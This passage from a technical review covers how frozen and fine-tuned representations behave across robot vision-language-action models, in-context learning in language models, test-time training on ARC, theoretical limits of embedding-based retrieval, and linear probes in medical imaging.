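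The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) treats gradient blocking as a refinement for several families of robot models. *LabVLA* (2026), a model for laboratory robots, uses it because training directly on movements made the pre-trained network's representations less reliable.

Frozen encoders seem to fail because of what they learned before they were frozen. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned a range of vision-language models into robot controllers by adding less than 1% new weights. Fine-tuning the vision encoder was essential for good control, while fine-tuning the language part mattered less. When they first trained a vision encoder on information relevant to control, performance improved consistently, even if they kept the encoder frozen during the main robot training.

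Fine-tuning on robot data can also degrade the visual features. In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) tested how well the robot model OpenVLA and the vision-language model it came from recognised pictures on boards in a simulated scene. The vision-language model had to answer whether a named picture was there and where, while OpenVLA had to put an object on the right board. The movement was kept easy so that failures would reflect lost recognition. The vision-language model scored 0.62 on weather symbols and OpenVLA 0.32. On traffic signs the scores were 0.48 and 0.29, but on colours both models scored 0.69. Colour is useful for picking the right object, while robot demonstrations rarely require the model to tell weather symbols apart.

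In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OpenVLA with LoRA on 1,400 simulated demonstrations and tested it in 13 changed settings, with new objects, backgrounds, instructions or starting positions. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model succeeded in 23% to 81% of attempts, depending on the setting, compared with 1% to 5% when the vision encoder was frozen. Because all 13 settings differed from training, these scores don't show whether the frozen version failed to learn the task or learned it but failed to generalise.

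A third version, which updated the encoder but added a second loss, did best in 12 of the 13 settings. The added loss kept the model's intermediate vectors for each part of an image similar to those of a separate, frozen vision encoder. Kachaev and colleagues also fitted linear probes on 100 ImageNet classes, which reached 79.9% accuracy before fine-tuning, 77.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 82.1% after fine-tuning with the added loss. The encoder thus had to change for the robot task, but it could do so without losing its general visual features.

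### Robots that learn tasks in sequence

A robot in use may have to learn one task after another. Recent work had found that large robot models hardly forget earlier tasks if training mixes in some old examples. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, checked whether this also holds when the scene changes. They trained π0 on four suites of ten simulated tasks, with half of each batch drawn from stored examples of earlier tasks. They measured forgetting as the average drop in a task's success rate from when the model learned it to later points in training.

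In familiar scenes, forgetting ranged from −0.04 to 0.03, so the model kept its skills there. When the camera, lighting, layout and other conditions changed, forgetting ranged from 0.16 to 0.48. Success in changed scenes often dropped to almost nothing after one or two further tasks, and the ordinary test did not detect this.

Most of the drift was outside the vision encoder. Ruiz and colleagues measured how similar the vectors in each part of the model were before and after the later tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. The vision encoder's scores in familiar and changed scenes differed by at most 0.02. The gap was larger in the layers that combine vision and language, and largest in the action module.

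They also fitted linear probes to predict the position of the object the robot had to move. Probes fitted on familiar scenes did badly in changed ones, often worse than always guessing the average position. Fitting probes on the changed scenes recovered much of the information. Meng and colleagues' experiment with mixed transformations had a similar result. The study covers one model and one training run, and its evidence is correlational, so it is still unknown whether refitting the action module alone would restore the lost skills.

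## Language models: fixed weights, representations that change with context

Image classifiers and robot models usually learn a new task by changing some of their weights, sometimes only those of the readout. A language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt while all its weights stay fixed, including those of its output layer. Its answers can then change only if the vectors that reach the output layer change.

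### How attention changes a word's vector

A transformer begins with a static embedding of each token, and its attention layers then add information from other tokens. Each layer multiplies the current vector h of every token by fixed matrices to get three more vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The token at position i then gets the new vector

h_i′ = h_i + Σ_j a_ij v_j, where a_ij = exp(q_i·k_j/√d) / Σ_l exp(q_i·k_l/√d)

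Here d is the length of the query. The attention weights a_ij are positive and add up to 1. In most language models, the sums cover the token itself and the tokens before it.

Suppose the table gives "bank" the vector (0, 0, 1) in both "river bank" and "savings bank". Let the value vectors be (1, 0, 0) for "river", (0, 1, 0) for "savings" and zero for "bank". If the scaled product q·k/√d is 2 between "bank" and the word before it, and 0 between "bank" and itself, the earlier word gets an attention weight of e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88. After this layer, "bank" has the vector (0.88, 0, 1) in "river bank" and (0, 0.88, 1) in "savings bank". The matrices are the same in both phrases, but the attention weights and values depend on the words.

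Labelled examples in a prompt change how a language model represents a new question, because the question's tokens can attend to them. In-context image classifiers such as CAML also rely on attention to labelled examples.

### One fixed function

Attention cannot supply a distinction that the fixed weights never make. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* states this formally. Two states of the world, each described by a text, belong to a model's separation set if at least one prompt, placed before each text, makes the model's next-token predictions differ between them. The weights alone determine this set. Updating them for a task can enlarge it, but prompting cannot, and neither can having the model write out intermediate steps, since those only make the context longer.

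Suppose two equally likely states fall outside the set, and the right next word is "yes" for one and "no" for the other. The model's average prediction loss is lowest when it gives each word a probability of one half. That loss is still one bit higher than the loss of a model that could distinguish the two states.

The result rules out rather little, because it follows directly from a definition that allows every possible prompt. It doesn't settle whether a few examples can teach the model a new rule about two states that it does distinguish.

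### A readout that reverses

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how far vectors can move while the weights stay fixed. They gave the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 3 factual questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, each followed by "yes" or "no". Using the vectors at the answer token, with no earlier conversation, they fitted a linear readout that separated right answers from wrong ones. The readout worked well on new questions.

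In the next experiment, a short exchange preceded each question. In it, the user says it is opposite day, and the assistant answers two questions wrongly. After this exchange, the same readout rated wrong answers to new questions as more factual than right ones. The weights and the readout had not changed, so the embedding must have changed with the context.

Lampinen and colleagues fitted a readout on questions from both settings and found a direction that separated true answers from false ones in either, so the information about which answers were true had survived. But this more robust readout failed in other conversations, one in which the assistant discusses its own consciousness and another in which it talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The readout stayed roughly accurate on basic science questions but swapped true and false on questions about the topic of the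 conversation. It did so even when the researchers replayed a script that a different model had written.

Developers therefore have to fit a probe for a frozen language model on the kinds of context in which they will use it. Meng and colleagues produced a similar failure by mixing several transformations of the same vectors, but in a language model the attention layers do the mixing.

### Flipped and arbitrary labels

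Swapping two labels, as in the "dax" and "wug" example, is the easiest new rule for a trainable readout because it only has to reverse its signs. A language model has to learn the swap from its context. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) tested this with tasks such as judging whether a review is positive or negative. The prompt contained 16 examples per class, all with the wrong label, and answers were graded by the original labels. A model that ignores the examples keeps its normal accuracy, while one that follows them by reversing every answer scores 100% minus that accuracy.

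The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every answer would have given 9.7%, so the model mostly adopted the new rule. Small models hardly changed their answers. The original GPT-3 models fell only to chance, so the examples weakened the old rule without establishing the new one.

Replacing the labels with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar" removes the conflict, since "foo" has no prior connection with praise or complaint. This change reduced accuracy only a little in large models and more in small ones. On some tasks, only the largest models did better than chance. For example, on one test of whether a sentence follows from another, the versions of Google's PaLM with 8 and 62 billion parameters scored near chance, but the version with 540 billion did well.

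Learning an arbitrary label and overriding a familiar one are separate abilities. Instruction tuning, which trains a model further on tasks phrased as instructions, raised the smallest PaLM's accuracy on arbitrary labels by 9.6 points, but it made models worse at following flipped labels. When all labels were flipped, ordinary PaLM's accuracy against the original labels fell as low as 31%, which shows that it was following the flipped ones, while the instruction-tuned versions never fell below chance. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), further training on tasks with arbitrary labels restored the ability to follow flipped labels, although the training included none. How well a frozen model learns a new mapping therefore depends on its earlier training.

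Newer small models have similar trouble. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with eight examples in the prompt. The altered examples swap the labels when there are two and permute them when there are more.

| Task | Accuracy with correct labels | Answers that follow altered labels | Guessing |
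|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 92.5% | 52.6% | 50% |
| Long film reviews | 93.7% | 51.6% | 50% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 77.6% | 27.0% | 33% |
| News topics | 85.6% | 20.8% | 25% |

On film reviews, the model followed the flipped labels about half the time, so it had neither kept the old rule nor learned the new one. Krishna Kumar concludes that few-shot prompts cannot override the meaning of labels in models of this size. He cites Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2024), who also found that label relationships from pre-training have a lasting effect that examples in the prompt do not overcome.

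The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that the model was still moving towards the new rule when the examples ran out. One flipped example lowered accuracy on reviews by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. Wei and colleagues had used four times as many examples.

A model that correctly labels more than 90% of film reviews can distinguish praise from complaint, so a developer could apply the flipped rule just by swapping the model's two answers. Loss of that distinction therefore can't explain these failures. The difficulty is getting the fixed network to make the swap itself.

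### Familiar words on a new map

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave familiar words new relations to each other, whereas flipped labels change what a model should answer about its inputs. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. The prompt listed the words along a long random walk on this grid, so each word was a neighbour of the one before. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, had to continue with a valid neighbour, and nothing in the prompt mentioned a grid.

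As the walk grew longer, the model gave sharply higher probability to valid neighbours. The words' vectors changed too. Park and colleagues averaged each word's vectors over the latest 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. With enough context, the plot looked like the grid. In a similar test with a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as their usual meanings would suggest, but almost opposite each other in a late layer, as they were on the ring.

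To measure the match, they added up the squared distances between the average vectors of neighbouring words:

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, so a low E means that neighbours have similar vectors. E reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that the model first learns the structure and then uses it.

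The new relations do not always replace the old ones. Language models already represent the days of the week as a ring in calendar order. When Park and colleagues arranged the days in a different order, the calendar ring remained in the two strongest directions, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model still learned to predict valid neighbours in the new order. A linear readout could in principle use either ring, since it can give weight to any direction, but a method based on overall similarity between vectors would mostly reflect the calendar order.

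### Copying as an explanation

*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) replicated the main finding, but researchers disagree about what the finding means. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) argues that the model may only be copying. An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head, units that each compute their own attention weights. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each word's vector. Induction heads use this information to find where the current word occurred earlier and predict the word that followed it there. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, "bird" is a valid step from "apple" now, so copying is enough for the task. Switching off these heads lowered accuracy substantially, while switching off other heads at random had little effect.

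The grid in the plots could be a by-product of the previous-token heads. In a random walk, the preceding word is always a neighbour, so averaging a word's vectors over many occurrences mixes in its neighbours. A small case shows what this does. Put four words A, B, C and D in a line and give each its own coordinate, so that every pair has a squared distance of 2. Now add to each word's vector the average of its neighbours' vectors:

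- A becomes (1, 1, 0, 0)
- B becomes (½, 1, ½, 0)
- C becomes (0, ½, 1, ½)
- D becomes (0, 0, 1, 1)

The squared distance from A is now 0.5 to B, 2.5 to C and 4 to D. The vectors reproduce the order of the line, although no step involved inferring that there was a line. When Arditi switched off the strongest induction heads in Llama, the grid remained visible but was not enough on its own for accurate predictions. Switching off the strongest previous-token heads broke up the grid.

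Park and colleagues had rejected copying as an explanation because the model's accuracy did not rise as perfect recall of earlier words would predict. That prediction assumes copying succeeds after one or two occurrences. Attention heads may need many more, so the mismatch does not rule them out. Arditi acknowledges that mixing does not explain why the grid appears only after many words, since the previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt.

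Other experiments tried to exclude copying by testing steps that the context had not shown. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-27B long walks on a 6-by-6 grid, followed by a five-word test walk. After a long context the model favoured valid neighbours, and it made almost no difference whether the test walk had appeared before. This excludes copying of long sequences but not of single steps, because the unseen test walks contained no four-word run from the context but could contain pairs from it.

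A harder version had 16 hidden positions with four similar words at each, and left some pairs of words out of the context. The model's preference for valid words extended to these pairs. Copying exact pairs can't produce that result, but a looser kind of copying might, since words with similar meanings start with similar vectors.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks from a grid and a ring that used the same 16 words. When the two were equally common, the vectors reflected both structures, in separate sets of directions. The researchers then computed the average difference between the vectors from grid prompts and those from ring prompts. Adding five times this difference to the last vector of a new ring prompt moved the predictions 45% of the way towards those for a grid. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, and neither did differences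 computed after shuffling the grid and ring labels.

The model therefore seems to have some general signal for which structure applies. Using this signal to promote particular steps absent from the prompt was much harder, so Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model combines copying with a representation of the overall structure.

They also replaced the last vector of a ring prompt with one from a grid prompt. In late layers, this transferred almost all of the preference for the grid, including for steps absent from the ring prompt. This is weaker evidence because, by the late layers, the transplanted vector already contains much of the prediction for the next word, and the model could have formed that prediction by copying from the grid prompt.

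### Using the map for another task

A structured representation is more useful if the model can apply it to tasks other than predicting the next step of the walk. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three sizes of Gemma 3 and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Its first test changed the task only slightly. The models reliably chose valid neighbours when they only had to continue a walk in their own unfinished reply. They did much worse when the same walk was in the user's message and they had to name the next word in their reply, even though their vectors reflected the grid about equally well in both cases.

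The second test was whether the models could learn a new rule for the same words. After the walk, the prompt gave examples that paired each word with the word two places below it on the grid, and the model had to do the same for a new word. Neither the walk nor the examples mentioned rows or columns. The open models reached about 40% at best on the 4-by-4 grid. They did about as well on a rule that moved one place, but a model can score 33% on that rule by picking any word that has appeared next to the given one.

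Some of the models exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word with its coordinates, so the examples themselves were not the obstacle. In the original test, the words' vectors matched the grid less well in the examples than during the walk. The structure was therefore partly gone by the time the model had to use it. Lepori and colleagues call such representations "inert" because the model makes little use of the structure, even though a researcher can find it in the vectors.

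Models that write out long reasoning before answering did better, though unevenly. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 (both 2025) had some success when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Gemini 2.5 solved the task almost perfectly when the prompt described the grid outright. When asked to identify the structure behind a walk, it often recognised a grid but sometimes failed to, even under lenient grading that did not check where it placed the words. Much of the difficulty was therefore in recovering the map from the walk and putting it into a usable form. Hints about the structure improved the results.

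### Separate vectors for the task and the query

In a standard transformer, the same vectors carry information about both the query and the examples. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* that these two kinds of information compete. They trained small transformers on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters followed by a query. One test reassigned the labels at random, so the model could answer only from the examples. Another left the query's class out of the examples, so the model had to recall the label from training (in-weight learning). Networks that did well on one test tended to do badly on the other. In networks with good recall, the vectors formed clear groups by character but hardly reflected the labels in the context. The reverse was true in networks that learned well from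 context.

Their alternative, CoQE (short for "context-query encoding"), computes two vectors separately. A sample encoder turns the query x into φ(x) without access to the examples. A task encoder reads the examples and outputs a vector ω. The prediction is the inner product

f(x) = ω·φ(x)

A linear rule that turns vectors into numbers belongs to the "dual space" of those vectors, which is why the paper's title includes the word "dual". The formula is the linear readout from the start of this report, except that the network computes the weights ω from the prompt in one pass, without training them for the new task.

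Chen and colleagues show that a simplified form of attention without the exponential function already works this way. For examples x₁, …, x_n with answers y₁, …, y_n, it gives

ω = (1/n) Σ y_i Θᵀφ(x_i)

where Θ is a fixed matrix. The four objects show what this formula can learn. Let Θ leave vectors unchanged, code colour and shape as +1 and −1, and put all four objects in the prompt. If the answer is +1 for squares and −1 for circles, the colour terms cancel and ω = (0, 1), which is the right readout. If the answer is +1 for the red square and the blue circle and −1 for the other two, both terms cancel. Then ω = (0, 0), and every object gets a score of zero. No other ω would work either, because the rule is not linear in these coordinates. Since φ(x) is a static embedding, the dimension bound for fixed features applies to CoQE's last step.

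Ordinary attention does not split in this way, as Chen and colleagues prove. The simplest case has two examples with answers 1 and 0 and keys k₁ and k₂. For a query vector q, leaving out the scaling, attention over the two examples gives

1/(1 + e^(−(k₁ − k₂)·q))

This is an S-shaped curve whose direction and steepness depend on the examples. No fixed φ with finitely many features of q can produce all such curves as weighted sums. Ordinary attention is therefore not subject to the dimension bound, but it no longer cleanly separates the task from the query.

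In practice, the separation helped with both kinds of learning. For classification, CoQE stores one vector per class from training and replaces it with a newly computed one when the class appears in the prompt. Chen and colleagues had to add noise to the scores during training. Without noise, CoQE reached 99.6% at recalling labels for the handwritten characters but only 55.1% on reassigned labels, where guessing gives 50%. With noise, it reached 89.3% on recall and 91.2% on reassigned labels. The next table shows the same tests on word vectors from three language models.

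| Source of word vectors | Transformer, reassigned labels | CoQE, reassigned labels | Transformer, recalled labels | CoQE, recalled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.1% | 65.4% | 96.7% | 94.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.3% | 75.0% | 98.8% | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.0% | 80.1% | 99.1% | 97.3% |

The transformers in this table learned nothing usable from context, so they are a weak comparison for large language models, which learn a great deal from it. Chen and colleagues tested only small models on synthetic tasks, and their theory covers only single-value answers. The design also needs a prompt that divides into examples and a query. In open-ended text, a model often needs the context to interpret the query itself, for example to tell which meaning of "bank" is intended, and a sample encoder without access to the context cannot do that.

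### Updating weights at test time

A developer can also train the model briefly on the examples of each new task, rather than relying on the prompt alone. The best-known results come from ARC, a collection of visual puzzles by François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after an unstated rule is applied, and the solver must apply that rule to another grid. The colours and shapes are familiar, but nearly every puzzle has its own rule.

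Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*, adapted a language model to each puzzle separately:

1. They left out one of the example pairs and treated it as a question, with the remaining pairs as its examples. Repeating this for each pair gave several small practice tasks.
2. They multiplied these tasks by rotating and flipping the grids and by exchanging colours.
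3. They trained a LoRA adapter on the practice tasks.
4. The adapted model solved the real question with all the examples in its prompt, and they discarded the adapter.

An eight-billion-parameter model reached 53.0% on the public validation puzzles. The extra training raised accuracy to as much as six times that of models that had trained on similar puzzles but kept their weights fixed at test time. In the same group's tests on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language and reasoning tasks, accuracy was 50.5% with ten examples only in the prompt and 57.8% with test-time training on those examples as well.

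Later work varied how much a model adapts. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model to choose its own practice data and training settings. On a small set of ARC puzzles, the model solved none from the prompt alone, 20% with test-time training before it had learned to make these choices, and 72.5% afterwards. They had selected puzzles that the model could solve with good training settings, so the comparison favours weight updates. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) trained a network with 76,000 weights from scratch on each puzzle and solved 20% of the evaluation set. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2026) extends test-time training to problems that have a score but no example answers, using reinforcement learning to update the model on a single problem.

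The gains on ARC don't show that updating the weights created distinctions that no prompt could bring out, though in principle it can. The training may have made existing distinctions easier to use, and the rotated and recoloured copies gave the adapted models practice that the prompt alone did not provide. Fitting a linear or nonlinear readout on the frozen model's vectors, using the same practice tasks, would help tell these explanations apart.

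### What the ARC-AGI-3 scores mean

The newest version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with small interactive games. Players must discover the rules and the goal by acting, without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported at the launch in March 2026 that people could solve every game while the leading models scored under 1%. By November 2026, the foundation had verified a score of 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard test setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

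Released language models normally run with fixed weights, but these scores alone do not show whether GPT-6.2 Astra's weights changed during a game. If they stayed fixed, the model learned the rules of unfamiliar games entirely through its context, which includes its observations, its written reasoning and any notes the test setup keeps. That would be strong evidence that a model with fixed weights can learn many new rules.

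The rise since March involves different models with newly trained weights, and their training may have included practice on similar games. The same model scored both 70.3% and 100%, so that gap shows how much the setup around a model can contribute.

Neither score measures the representation alone, because a game also tests exploration, memory and planning. Still, given these scores, it is risky to assume that current models would fail on word grids as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did. Repeating the test of Lepori and colleagues on models from late 2026 would show whether they can also apply a map that they have only seen as a list of words.

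## Frozen embeddings in search and other applied systems

For each query, a search engine uses a new rule to select results from the same documents. In embedding-based search, an encoder turns each document into a vector v once, and the system stores the vectors. When a query arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector u of the same length, and the system returns the documents with the highest inner products u·v.

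The query vector acts as the weights of a linear readout. As in CoQE, a network computes these weights in one pass, without training on the new rule. The document vectors can't adapt to the query because the system computes them beforehand, and changing the encoder would mean recomputing them all.

No linear readout on the colour and shape of the four toy objects could learn the rule "red square or blue circle", and for the same reason no query vector can return exactly those two objects as its top two results.

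### Which sets of documents a query can return

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, ask how many dimensions the vectors need if any k of n documents might be the right answer to some query. They give all vectors length 1 and require a margin γ, meaning that every relevant document must score at least 2γ above every irrelevant one. Their proof counts how many query vectors fit into the space:

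1. Take two different sets of k documents, S and T, with query vectors u and u′. Some document i is only in S, and some document j is only in T.
2. Query u scores i at least 2γ above j, and query u′ scores j at least 2γ above i. Adding these gives (u − u′)·(vᵢ − vⱼ) ≥ 4γ.
3. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so vᵢ − vⱼ has length at most 2. The queries u and u′ must therefore be at least 2γ apart.
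4. Balls of radius γ around all the query vectors then don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d such balls fit.

There is one query for each set of k documents, so

d ≥ log(number of sets)/log(1 + 1/γ)

With a million documents and γ = 0.1, this gives at least 12 dimensions for k = 2, 52 for k = 10, 425 for k = 100 and 3,296 for k = 1,000. Web-scale search mostly uses fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096.

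The margin is essential to this result. Without it, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for any number of documents, as follows from a 1985 result by Alon, Frankl and Rödl. For k = 2, number the documents and store document t as (1, t, t², t³, t⁴). To retrieve documents a and b, use the coefficients of

½ − (t − a)²(t − b)²

as the query. Documents a and b score ½, and every other document scores −½ or less, so five numbers per document can serve every pair.

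This scheme is useless in practice because the scores become almost identical once the vectors are scaled to length 1. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) analyse a five-dimensional construction whose guaranteed margin with 46 documents is only about 10⁻⁸, so rounding the stored numbers could easily change the results.

Weller and colleagues also tested what optimisation can achieve without an encoder or text. They gave every document and query its own free vector and trained the vectors directly on the correct answers, with two correct documents per query (k = 2). They added documents until training could no longer get every query right, which happened at about 10 documents with 4 dimensions, 120 with 20 and 626 with 45. A cubic curve fitted to these results suggests a limit of 250 million documents for 4,096 dimensions, but that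 is an extrapolation to about 90 times the largest dimension they tested.

### How many dimensions are enough

Bangachev and colleagues address whether an embedding with that many dimensions exists, which a lower bound can't show. They first find that, with unlimited dimensions, the largest possible margin is about 1/(2√k) when n is much larger than k.

The reason is that a query with margin γ scores the average of its k relevant vectors at least 2γ above the average of the rest, so the two averages must be at least 2γ apart. But the average of k randomly chosen vectors is typically within about 1/√k of the average of the others, so some sets are at least that close. Therefore 2γ can't exceed about 1/√k.

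A margin of 0.1 is therefore impossible for k above about 25, whatever the number of dimensions. The figures of 425 and 3,296 dimensions are for a target that no embedding could reach. The formula of Weller and colleagues gives 275 dimensions for a million documents when k = 100 and the margin is 0.025, half the largest possible.

Bangachev and colleagues then prove that a number of dimensions of order k log n is enough to get almost the best margin:

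1. For a given query, flip the sign of every irrelevant document's vector. A query vector with margin m exists exactly when every weighted average of the resulting vectors has length at least m. This condition involves only the document vectors.
2. Every weighted average lies within 1/√T of a plain average of T of the vectors, with repeats allowed. It is therefore enough to check plain averages with T of order 1/m², which is of order k. Over all queries together, there are at most (2n)^T of them.
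3. A random projection can nearly preserve the lengths of M vectors with a number of dimensions of order log M. Here log M is at most T log(2n), which is of order k log n.

The projected document vectors still meet the condition in the first step, so suitable query vectors exist for them too. Using random vectors reduces the number of dimensions needed to order k log(n/k) for a margin of order 1/√k, and Bangachev and colleagues prove that this is the minimum for such a margin, up to a constant factor. For k = 10, going from a million documents to a billion raises log(n/k) by only 60%. The constants in the proof are too large to predict how many dimensions a real system needs, but the slow growth helps explain why vectors with about 1,000 numbers can work for very large collections.

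Much of the difficulty in the free-vector test also came from the training loss. Weller and colleagues used InfoNCE, which applies softmax to a query's scores and rewards a high probability for the relevant documents. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the test with a sigmoid loss, which treats each query-document pair as a separate yes-or-no question. For k = 2 and up to 240 documents, the sigmoid loss succeeded with close to the minimum of five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents, while InfoNCE needed more dimensions as documents were added.

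They suggest that InfoNCE makes relevant documents compete for probability. Two documents can't both have a probability above one half, and if one scores slightly higher, sharpening the softmax drives the other's probability towards zero. Training therefore pushes their scores to be equal, which search doesn't require. This may not fully explain the original test, because Weller and colleagues' formula sums the probabilities of the relevant documents before taking the logarithm, so those documents don't compete in this way.

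### LIMIT

Free vectors show what is possible, but a real encoder has to compute its vectors from text. Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT to test real encoders. Each of its 50,000 documents lists fewer than 50 things that an invented person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes one particular thing. Each query has exactly two correct answers. These pairs are all drawn from the same 46 people and include nearly every possible pair of them. A small version of the dataset contains only those 46 people's documents.

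The table shows recall, the share of relevant documents that appear in the top 100 or top two results. Guessing would give 0.2% in the first column of scores and 4.3% in the second.

| System | Numbers per document | Top 100 of 50,000 | Top 2 of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 12.9% | 38.4% |
| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 8.3% | 29.5% |
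| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| Snowflake Arctic | 1,024 | 3.3% | 19.4% |
| ModernColBERT | One vector per token | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| BM25 (keyword matching) | One per word in the vocabulary | 93.6% | 97.8% |

The first six systems were leading single-vector encoders in 2025. They failed on these simple questions even though the text contained the information needed to answer them. When Weller and colleagues gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries in one prompt, it answered every query correctly. Its weights were also fixed, but it could read each document with the queries in view. Reading documents this way would take far too much computation for a first search through millions of them.

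Weller and colleagues attribute the results on LIMIT to limited dimension, but their own free-vector test suggests another cause, since 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 documents and the encoders had at least 1,024. The vectors would need 46 dimensions if every relevant document had to score exactly 1 and every other exactly 0. Search only needs to rank relevant documents above the others, which is a weaker requirement than the small squared error in Hsu's theorem.

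Free vectors can be fitted to the answers, though, while an encoder has to represent each person before the queries are known. A rough calculation suggests that 1,024 dimensions would be enough for this as well. Suppose each possible like has a random vector of length 1, and each person is represented by the sum of the vectors for their likes. The query is the vector for the like being searched for. If everyone has 50 likes, people with that like score about 1 and others about 0, with a random error whose standard deviation is √(50/1,024) = 0.22. The cutoff for the top 100 of 50,000 people is then about 0.64, and about 95% of the relevant people would score above it. Snowflake Arctic, with the same number of dimensions, retrieved 3.3% of the relevant people in its top 100.

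The failure on LIMIT therefore seems to lie mainly in what the encoders learned to compute. When Weller and colleagues fine-tuned a 1,024-dimension encoder on about 2,000 similar examples that used other likes, it still put only 11.2% of the relevant documents in its top 100. When they trained it on the test questions themselves, it put 96.5% of the relevant documents in the top two, and a 32-dimension version put 85.5% there. The network could produce suitable vectors, but the similar examples did not teach it a general way to do so. A larger training set or a different loss might teach it one.

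There may be a good reason why encoders don't learn the random-vector scheme. The scheme gives "glasses" and "spectacles" unrelated vectors, while an encoder trained for meaning gives related words similar vectors. That probably makes it harder to keep dozens of likes separate within one vector. BM25 keeps them separate but handles synonyms poorly. When Weller and colleagues replaced the likes in the small version's documents with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 39%.

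Dimension could still matter for searches where many documents are relevant and they can occur in any combination. Weller and colleagues argue that such combinations will become more common as people add conditions to queries, as in "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels". But the sets people ask for usually have something in common. Bangachev and colleagues' theorem requires fewer dimensions when the sets allow a larger margin, so the worst case over all possible sets is probably a poor guide to ordinary search. Bangachev and colleagues experimented only with free vectors, so their results don't show that a sigmoid loss would fix a real text encoder. Weller and colleagues report that text encoders almost never use this loss because it performs worse for them.

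### Lung nodules and dividing cells

Medical imaging provides some of the clearest cases in which a linear probe was not enough. The survey *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* includes its own comparison on LUNA25, a set of 6,163 three-dimensional scans of lung nodules. The task was to tell malignant nodules from benign ones, scored by AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Best validation AUROC | Final training loss |
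|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 0.595 | 0.305 |
| Different learning rates for different layers | 0.826 | 0.048 |
| Unfreezing the layers gradually | 0.875 | 0.142 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.900 | 0.130 |

The probe did badly on its training data too, so overfitting was not the main problem. Either the frozen vectors lacked the necessary detail or a linear readout couldn't use it. The comparison included no nonlinear readout that could distinguish between these explanations. The scores are also the best that each method reached on the validation data during training, which tends to inflate all the scores.

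Ammeling, Ganz and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, tested encoders pre-trained on large collections of tissue images. The task was to distinguish dividing cells from similar-looking cells, which helps doctors judge how aggressive a tumour is. They trained on one of five tumour types, then tested on the same type and on the other four. The tumours came from humans and dogs, and some were scanned with different scanners. The table shows average AUROC for three of the six pathology encoders and for a small general-purpose model, DINOv3.

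| Encoder | Probe, same type | Probe, new types | LoRA, same type | LoRA, new types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-optimus-0 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Virchow2 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Phikon | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| DINOv3, small | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

A standard ResNet-50, pre-trained on ImageNet and then fully fine-tuned, scored 0.87 on the same type and 0.74 on new types. It beat every linear probe on a pathology encoder, even though those encoders had been trained on far more relevant images.

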